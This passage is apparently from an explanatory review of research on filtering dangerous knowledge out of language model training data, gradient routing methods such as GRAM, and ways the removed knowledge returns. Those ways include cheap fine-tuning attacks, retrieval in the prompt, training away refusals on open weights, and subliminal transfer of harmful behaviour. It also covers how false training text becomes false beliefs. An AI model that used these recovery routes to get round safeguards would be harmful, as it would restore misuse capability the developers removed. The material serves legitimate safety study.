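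Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. Toxic text is different because it consists mostly of common words combined in hostile ways. If they are right, a filtered model should struggle to tell two unfamiliar subjects apart. Consistent with this, probes on small token-filtered models separated medical text from other text about as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to make it treat questions about vaccines differently from questions about pathogens.

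### How much do labelling errors matter?

When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made token filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold, which removes more text, compensates for a weak classifier. Large models can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but loss rises somewhat on every subject.

The filter was roughly ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training than when it ran from the beginning, so a developer can't save much effort by filtering only the last and smallest part of the data.

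All of this depends on the developer finding most of the unwanted text. Any text that a filter misses trains the whole network as usual. Gradient routing is meant to limit the damage from such text.

### Steering what the model learns

After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how much to raise or lower each weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on how the text is labeled. If text about viruses can change only a small reserved set of weights, then knowledge about viruses should collect there, and deleting those weights should remove it.

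Cloud and colleagues proposed the technique in 2024. Their version blocked the gradient at the model's activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. This kept flagged text from changing some of the general weights, but it let some information through to others and disturbed the updates to the weights that were supposed to learn. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with the 2024 method performed about as well at the end of training as an ordinary filtered model did a fifth of the way through.

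Their own version, Selective Gradient Masking, computes the gradient in full and then sets it to zero for the weights that should not change. In every layer, it reserves a small share of the network for the forget domain, for example 64 of 4,096 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text). Training then depends on the label:

- On text labelled as forget, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
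- On text confidently labelled as retain, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, which can be most of the corpus, training proceeds as normal.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method could improve on a filter in the third case. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, they respond strongly to any text about it, labelled or not, and so take most of the resulting update. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues tested it with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the general weights.

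In one run, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.7 percent.

By the same measure, a filter always leaks 100 percent of what it misses. The method's leakage stayed between about 0.5 and 2 percent, even when up to 40 percent of the Spanish had no label. But Spanish is unusually easy to isolate because so many of its words never appear in English text.

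### What the masking costs

Shilov and colleagues ran a harder test on English Wikipedia, using a 254-million-parameter model and biology as the knowledge to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier labels whole articles, so the labels missed any biology in articles on other subjects. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

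They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty, the share of training compute an unfiltered model could save and still reach the same loss. A 95 percent penalty equals a 20-fold slowdown, and a 99 percent penalty equals a 100-fold slowdown.

| Compute penalty | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to remove) | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment (to keep) | 7% | 67% | 38% |
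| General knowledge (to keep) | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology, and it damaged neighbouring subjects much less than the strict filter did, though more than the weak one. Its penalty on general knowledge was 5 percent relative to an unfiltered model (6 percent elsewhere in the paper). The filters have negative penalties because their models used the compute saved on biology to train on more general text. Masking is therefore 15 to 20 percentage points behind the filtered models on general knowledge. Both filters already removed most of the measurable biology, so whether masking is worth this loss depends on how inaccurate the available labels are.

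Masking was also about as hard to reverse as filtering. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 92 million for the strictly filtered one. A model treated with RMU, a leading method for unlearning after training, needed only 13 million.

In principle, this kind of training gives the developer two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. In the main Wikipedia setup, however, the model with the reserved weights was already poor at biology, with an 85 percent penalty before anything was deleted. A looser setup cut this penalty to 30 percent, but deletion then raised it to 88 percent, somewhat less than filtering achieves. A method meant to produce both models needs to teach the subject well while keeping that knowledge removable.

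### GRAM: a module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The team, mainly from the software company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic. They want developers to be able to switch several dual-use subjects on or off separately within a single model, for example by enabling virology only for a vetted biosecurity laboratory.

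Each layer of a standard language model contains a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position in the text separately. GRAM keeps this block as the core and places a smaller auxiliary module beside it for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

output = core(input) + m₁ · module₁(input) + m₂ · module₂(input) + …

Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. During training, the text's label determines which modules are on. This differs from a mixture-of-experts model, in which the network learns which parts to use for each token.

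When the model trains on restricted text, such as a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, while the core learns from it with a probability that the developer sets, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. Setting the probability to zero gives the strongest separation, but the core then learns nothing from virology papers, not even ordinary English. Setting it to one makes the model better at everything, including the subjects the developer wants to remove.

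On general text, the algorithm always trains the core. In a fraction of cases (0.2 in the main experiment), it also switches on one module at random and trains that too. Without this step, switching on a module later would disturb the model's performance on ordinary text. If the algorithm takes this step every time, the core comes to depend on the modules and works badly alone.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio:

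compute ratio = training steps the unfiltered model needed to reach this loss ÷ training steps in its full run

A model with a ratio of 1 matches the finished unfiltered model, and one with a ratio of 0.5 matches it halfway through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the model should keep and as low as possible for those it should lack. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown can't be converted into a compute ratio of 0.00014. GRAM's ratio compares a model with earlier stages of one training run at a fixed size, while the slowdown compares it with separate, smaller models that each finished training.

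### Trying it on children's stories

The first test used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, got modules in a 26-million-parameter model. The team compared GRAM with three alternatives:

- Filtering trained five separate models, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one topic.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trained one model on the general stories, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each topic.
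- MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trained a model on everything and then pushed it towards random guesses on the topics to remove.

| Compute ratio | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

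GRAM scores within about 0.02 of filtering in every column and takes one training run instead of five. Even the filtered models score 0.78 on removed topics, because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing how children's stories go. LoRA scores lower on removed topics partly because it is worse at stories in general. After a little fine-tuning on the removed topics, the MaxEnt model performed almost as well on them as the unfiltered model, which suggests that it had suppressed the knowledge rather than lost it.

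One story opening given to GRAM had a boy waking to a strange whirring sound outside his home. The model continued with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and wrote an equally fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

### Four dual-use subjects

The more realistic test used models of 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that any difference in results between the two would reflect their subject rather than their format.

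GRAM nearly matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, while filtering needed five times as much training compute to cover the same five combinations. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. When the researchers gradually turned the module up from 0 to 1, performance on virology rose steadily while performance on general text stayed level. In sample sentences, switching off a module made the model worse mainly at technical terms such as "fission" and "viral", and its performance on ordinary words barely changed.

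To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted this fine-tuning about equally well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The test represents an attacker with limited means. EleutherAI's longest attacks used 300 million tokens.

LoRA did as well as GRAM in this test, so it is unclear whether GRAM's more complicated training is worthwhile. LoRA only requires training a model on filtered data and then adding the subjects back one at a time. The add-on's structure seems to matter little. In a side experiment with 100-million-parameter models, the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA add-ons and LoRA's add-ons as small feed-forward modules, and performance depended almost entirely on the training method. The team also notes that small amounts of restricted data and a single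 pass through it favour LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much larger amounts.

GRAM did better in two situations, one of which is when several subjects are switched on together. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse in every subject when its add-ons were combined. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16.

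### When half the labels are missing

The other situation is incomplete labelling, which the researchers tested by removing the labels from half of the training data and training 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so about half of the restricted material went into training the general model. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it, relying on absorption to put most of the virology knowledge in the virology module.

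With every module off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, but its ratio on general text was also slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. This is the best evidence for gradient routing over filtering, because no developer has perfect labels for trillions of tokens. It also agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding for Spanish.

Roland and colleagues got this result only after changing the design. They shrank each module from 10 percent of the size of a standard feed-forward block to 1.25 percent and made the core slightly smaller. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic errors. It might miss everything in Russian, or every paper from a new branch of virology, and then the module would have no labelled examples of that kind to start from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question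 for future research.

### Larger models

In experiments so far, removal has worked better as models grow, at least by relative measures. One could plausibly expect the opposite, because larger models learn more from fewer examples. The slowdown Rathi and Radford measured increased with model size for both token and document filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual test, leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

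Roland and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, seven from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training data along with the models and kept the restricted subjects at one percent of the general data. In the version they tracked, virology stayed on and the other three subjects were off. As the models grew, the compute ratio fell on the removed subjects but stayed close to 1 on general text, and the results for GRAM and LoRA both stayed close to those for filtering. They suggest that a small model trained on cybersecurity papers mostly learns general English from them, which a filtered model can learn elsewhere. In their account, a larger model already knows the English and learns about cybersecurity from the papers, so filtering takes more away from it.

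The results at the largest sizes are weaker evidence than the number of data points suggests, because the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributes to changing how gradients were combined at that size without adjusting another setting to match.

Larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but this is partly because the test always gave the attacker the same half a million tokens, a smaller share of what a larger model trains on. When Rathi and Radford let the attacker continue until the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute.

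Relative measures also don't show how much a model can actually do, which matters most for misuse. A compute ratio compares each model with an unfiltered one of the same size, which also improves with scale. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their larger models were still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A 5-billion-parameter model that performs only as well as its unfiltered counterpart did partway through training may know far more about cybersecurity than a 50-million-parameter model trained on every available paper. A developer who needs to keep a model below a fixed level of danger therefore can't conclude from a falling ratio that filtering will be enough for a larger model.

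The trend may also not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse if sufficiently capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful that a user puts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning (planting harmful text in a training corpus), in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If harmful documents that a filter misses have the same effect, the filter must become more accurate as the corpus grows.

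### From experiment to product

There is less evidence for GRAM than for filtering. Roland and colleagues measured only next-token loss and did not test the models on exams or free-response questions. Loss usually predicts performance on other tasks fairly well, but Rathi and Radford's results show that a very large difference on one measure can be a modest one on another.

The GRAM models also never went through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. A developer would have to decide which modules to switch on during that stage. If the virology module is on, the core might pick up some virology from the examples, but if it is off, the module might not work properly with the finished assistant. Roland and colleagues did not test either choice, and they say post-training could strengthen or erode the separation.

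Anthropic had not used the method in any production model when the team published its results in July 2026. Building it into a large training run would take considerable engineering work, which may deter developers. Some subjects may also be impossible to separate cleanly with any of these methods. For example, vaccine design and pathogen enhancement draw on much of the same virology, so a module that holds knowledge of one will probably hold much of the other.

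## How can filtered knowledge come back?

After its release, a filtered model can gain the knowledge it lacks in several ways. Someone can train it further on the filtered subject, or on text written by another model that has the knowledge. The model can also look the subject up while answering a question, or work out missing facts from related ones. Further training requires access to the weights, but if the model can search the web, a well-chosen request may be enough.

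### Later training

EleutherAI's filtered language models still trailed the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute and academic partners in October, found much less resistance to relearning in models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings. It can then estimate how a mutation would affect a protein, which helps in designing medicines but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release such models with open weights.

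The researchers used the popular ESM-2 design to train models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 49 million protein sequences. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the total. These proteins were far easier to find than dangerous text is, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from.

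The filter worked, and its effect grew with model size. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect, and the researchers calculated how well each ranking correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

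The damage varied across viral families, however. Retroviruses accounted for roughly 77 percent of the 3-billion-parameter model's losses in predicting viral sequences, probably because the unfiltered model was best at predicting that family. In the mutation test, the correlation for the influenza family fell by just 0.018. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering, so filtering had little knowledge to remove for many families.

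The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, until each matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the computation needed for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and the prices assume 4 US dollars an hour for an H100, a data-centre processor.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate cost |
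|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–2 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Performance on proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists recovered sooner, at a cost of about 4 to 6 dollars for a model with 650 million parameters. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was about a tenth of the gain on viral ones. Retraining a filtered protein model of this size is therefore not expensive, whereas Rathi and Radford expected that retraining a filtered language model would remain quite expensive for an adversary.

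### Why did the language models hold out longer?

The difference in cost is small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, based on their interpretation that the reported 17 hours covered four runs. They treat this as the cost of reversing the filter, but EleutherAI's models had recovered only part of the filtered knowledge by the end of a run.

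The attacks also used different amounts of data. The largest protein model caught up after somewhere between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens (one amino acid each). EleutherAI stopped at about 300 million. Another billion tokens might have closed the remaining gap, or the models might have stopped improving.

The type of data probably matters more. The protein attack trained on the same task it was scored on, with sequences from the same viral families. EleutherAI fine-tuned on research papers and tested with exam questions, so its models had to pick facts out of prose and use them in another format. A language model can recover very quickly when the test resembles the training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a web corpus, trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on medical papers. The largest filtered model caught up with the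 unfiltered one in loss on such papers after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

| | Largest model | Test | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.1 million |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 800–1,300 million |
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | Biology exam | Not reached at 300 million |

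A model's loss on medical papers depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which it can learn with a little training. If a filtered model's loss falls to that of an unfiltered one, this is therefore weak evidence that it has learned medicine. An exam is a better test of what it could tell someone.

Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the studies disagree about its effect. Larger protein models needed more fine-tuning tokens to recover, but in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments the number fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at 1 billion. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But even a hundredfold increase would raise it to only about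 8,000 dollars, which many organisations could afford.

They also gave their attacker the sequences that the filter had removed, and left the cost of finding them out of the total. This is fair for viral proteins, since most of the sequences are public. But EleutherAI argued that for weapons knowledge in text, getting the right documents could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Restricting access to the data may therefore protect better than the filter itself. The protein results give this some support. At 650 million parameters, removing some viral families from the training data mostly left performance on the others intact, so withholding data on a dangerous family should limit what a model can do with that family in particular.

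A developer can also try to make the fine-tuning harder. Every 50 steps, Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining to train the model to increase its loss on some of the removed medical documents. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but it did somewhat worse on biology and general questions. At the processor speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, though, training a model of this size on 2 million tokens would take less than a minute on one H100.

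### Search and tools

An attacker may be able to restore filtered knowledge without retraining the model. EleutherAI's filtered models answered questions about the missing subject well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, and a search tool can put it there automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists online retrieval as one of the limits on what any training-time safeguard can guarantee. An attacker with an open-weight model can also connect it to a private collection of documents, so that no search company can see or block the requests.

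The amount of text a model can process at once has also grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, can take in a million tokens, or roughly 160 research papers of the average length in EleutherAI's proxy collection.

In 2025, EleutherAI argued that a model with a search tool adds little danger because its user could do the search without it. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in that study, has since written that this view was too closely tied to the chatbots of the time. He notes that he can program but still gains a great deal from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone who can find and read the right papers might similarly gain from an agent that compares them, plans the work and corrects mistakes. The public availability of the documents therefore matters less as agents can do more of the task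 by themselves.

### Working out what is missing

A model may also be able to reconstruct missing facts from the text that remains after filtering. It would do this through out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from its training data that is not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that spoke German. When they later addressed the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training text had only described that behaviour.

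*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that no single training document stated. In one of its five tasks, the documents gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The fine-tuned model could identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when the model failed to draw the same conclusion from examples in its prompt. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

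Both models are now several generations old, and later studies have found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can interpret examples of behaviour using facts stated in earlier training data. Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour beyond that task. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as though it lived in that century.

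These experiments show that deleting every explicit statement of a fact may not be enough to hide it. They are weaker evidence that a model could rebuild a subject that was filtered out. The model that identified Paris had already learned about Paris and only had to match the clues to it, whereas a well-filtered model might have no such concept. None of these experiments tested whether a model could recover dangerous technical knowledge from a filtered corpus.

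Protein models offer a closer test. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 percent of the model's original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral tests. Data that the filter allowed could therefore restore part of the ability. However, the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead.

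Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates AI training data, found similar signs in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded dangerous pathogens from its training data. The company and several research partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

A more capable model could also work out the filtered knowledge by reasoning from what it still knows. Scientists developed today's dangerous technologies from more general knowledge, so in principle a model could do the same. The filtering experiments can't rule this out, because most of them used small models with little reasoning ability. Removing enough chemistry and biology to prevent it would make a model much less useful to scientists.

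### Text written by another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models. If the writing model knows a subject that the developer has filtered out, its text may state the missing facts. A filter can look for those facts as it would in any other document.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that some traits can pass from one model to another through text that contains no sign of them. They gave one model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy also came to favour owls. Harmful behaviour passed between models in the same way, through data in which a filter for objectionable content would have found nothing to remove.

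The effect largely disappeared when the writing and learning models came from different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If both models start from the same weights, a sufficiently small training step on the first model's output moves the second model towards the first, whatever the text is about. The numbers seem to carry statistical patterns that affect only a network with nearly the same weights.

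This makes subliminal learning a concern mainly for developers who fine-tune a model on the output of another model that started from the same weights. A filtered model trained from scratch would not normally share its starting weights with the unfiltered model that generated some of its data. The experiments also transferred preferences and behavior rather than factual knowledge, so they are weak evidence that lists of numbers could teach virology.

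Model-written text can have unexpected effects even without this mechanism. EleutherAI asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite its proxy papers with false information. One version had errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was full of high-school cell biology. EleutherAI expected the false papers to suppress the models' knowledge further, but fine-tuning the filtered models on them often raised their exam scores. The team suspects that the biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained small models to imitate another model on filtered data and found that the missing capability was hard to restore.

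### The dispute over frontier models

The experiments so far involved models far smaller than frontier models, and developers have published little about filtering at frontier scale. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged its appeal, since a model without the knowledge would be safe even if someone bypassed its refusals or stole its weights. But he reported that removing only text directly about weapons had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He expected that better results would require removing so much biology and chemistry that Anthropic's models would be much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies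 on classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, and it can update them when new attacks appear.

O'Brien welcomed the account but asked for the details needed to judge it:

- How much harmless neighbouring knowledge did the models lose for each reduction in dangerous knowledge?
- Did Anthropic use a simple keyword list or a filter with several stages?
- Did it replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which he says had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology in his own work?
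- Did it test the models with textbook questions or with realistic tasks designed by experts?
- Did it run the full experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

Without these answers, Wei's post is useful testimony but weak evidence about how well filtering can work. It may also conflict less with Anthropic's published results than it appears. Chen and colleagues reported a 33 percent relative reduction, which was a fall of only 2.9 percentage points. A researcher could find that encouraging, while someone responsible for a product's safety could find it too small.

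Moonshot has since reported results for a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5 percent. The measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

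Moonshot's new Kimi model is only a partial test of filtering. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from midtraining and reinforcement learning, but does not mention pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering lost most of its effect when it began partway through training. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot tried to preserve.

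### Would a safeguard against search make filtering unnecessary?

One argument for Wei's position is that even a perfect filter would be unnecessary. The filtered model would know nothing dangerous, but it could still find dangerous information online and reason about it. The developer would therefore have to train the model not to do so, or monitor its use. On this argument, if either safeguard worked, it would also stop an unfiltered model from giving dangerous answers.

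This argument is persuasive for a closed model with a very reliable classifier that checks its answers. Such a classifier works the same way whether the information came from the weights or the web, so filtering would add little protection and would somewhat reduce the model's scientific ability.

Developers can also block certain websites or look for suspicious search queries. These measures make filtering more useful, because they protect against dangerous knowledge only if the model can't already answer from memory. The argument also depends on the information being easy to find. If an important document is obscure, or its publisher has withdrawn it, a model trained on it might be the easiest way to get its contents.

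Safeguards also fail. If a classifier misses one dangerous request in a hundred, an unfiltered model could answer all of the missed requests from memory, while a filtered model could answer only those for which it found the right information. Filtering still helps when that information is easy to find, though the benefit may be small.

The argument fails most clearly for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. O'Brien made this point in his reply to Wei, noting that developers have no lasting post-training safeguard for these models. He has since stressed that filtering isn't enough for them either, and worries that his earlier work made it look too promising. He wants developers to invest in ways to stop an open-weight model from learning dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when a prompt supplies it.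 None of the defences that EleutherAI tested withstood an attack that both trained the model on such knowledge and supplied it in the prompt.

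## How does false text in the training data become a false belief?

The filters described so far mostly target text that is dangerous because it is accurate. False text is a different problem because the corpus usually contains the correct claim too. A model trains on text by people who think flu vaccines cause flu and text by people who explain why they don't, and it gets better at predicting both. Which claim it comes to treat as true depends on how often each appears, how consistent the false version is, and what the model has already learned.

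### Falsehoods that models imitate

The best-known early evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model tested, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Even "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the person's.

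Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. A model that repeats a superstition, for example, has learned what people tend to write, and a larger model may learn this more thoroughly. In contrast, a larger model should make fewer multiplication errors, because these occur when a model has not learned the pattern in its data well enough.

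TruthfulQA may exaggerate how much worse larger models do. Of its questions, 437 were kept only if the largest GPT-3 model did not consistently answer them correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But larger models also did worse in other model families, and they did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception.

Later results suggest that the trend is not inevitable. Assistants released soon afterwards, such as InstructGPT, scored higher on the benchmark, but still well below the human score. Ren and colleagues found that newer models with more training compute tended to be more accurate. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from post-training.

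### Why scattered errors lose to the truth

Models often favour the correct answer even when their training data contradicts itself. One proposed explanation is compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because predictable text takes few bits to record. One set of rules produces all the correct answers to arithmetic problems, so a model can learn those rules once. If the wrong answers follow no common rule, the model has to memorise each one separately. On this theory, a false system with a simple rule should be about as easy to learn as the truth, so the model should not favour either.

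Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea on small models trained from scratch. The main training corpus contained 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. In one version the incorrect solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can be misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose there are ten, and a model with no preference simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the wrong ones, so each gets 0.05. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer by ten to one, although the model is evenly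 split between right and wrong. Krestnikov instead adds up the wrong answers:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. The table compares the two measures. For the false rule, it includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions were the same length, because shorter text tends to get a higher probability.

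| Model parameters | Random errors: correct answer wins pairwise | Random errors: share for correct answer | One false rule: share for correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

At 86 million parameters, the model modestly favored the truth over random errors but did not favor it over the false rule. With random errors, a second corpus gave almost the same share, 59.4 percent. Small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares do not show that they favored errors. In a related test, even the smallest model trained only on correct solutions had a share of just 64 percent.

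The same pattern appeared in models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters. The correct answer's share was about 55 to 57 percent against random errors and about 50 percent against a single false rule. The preference for truth was no stronger in these larger models, though they also differed in design and training data.

Models also failed to favour the truth in ordinary prose when the falsehoods were consistent. Krestnikov made the same substitutions throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version of a new paragraph only 46 to 49 percent of the time. On the maths problems, when the false rule accounted for 60 percent of the solutions, models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons. When it accounted for 80 percent of the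 solutions, they preferred the false answer in 90 percent of comparisons.

There is less evidence that compression is the cause. In the revised paper, Krestnikov withdraws three claims from the first version, including that models reject a false system more strongly when it takes more information to describe. When the false rule required the model to store 64 numbers instead of one, the share for the correct answer did not rise. Krestnikov now presents compression as the motivation for the experiments and does not claim to have measured it.

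Whether the model could predict the errors seems to matter more. In another test, the errors varied between problems, but a digit visible in each problem determined which error appeared. The share for the correct answer then fell to about 43 to 45 percent. It is unclear whether the models had moved towards the false system or had just become less certain, because the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer used in training. In an exception to the main result, the models favored the correct answer over a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution, even though the rule was consistent.

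These results come from small models and mostly from artificial maths problems, so they are only suggestive about misinformation on the web. Still, a popular myth is more like the false rule than like random errors. People who believe that flu vaccines cause flu, for example, all make roughly the same claim and often give the same reasons.

### How much false text does it take?

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied models that had already learned the correct facts. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts. The text came in several styles, including encyclopedia entries, news stories and forum posts, and the researchers varied how much of it was false. In the false text, for example, hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck, or the fastest animal is the tiger.

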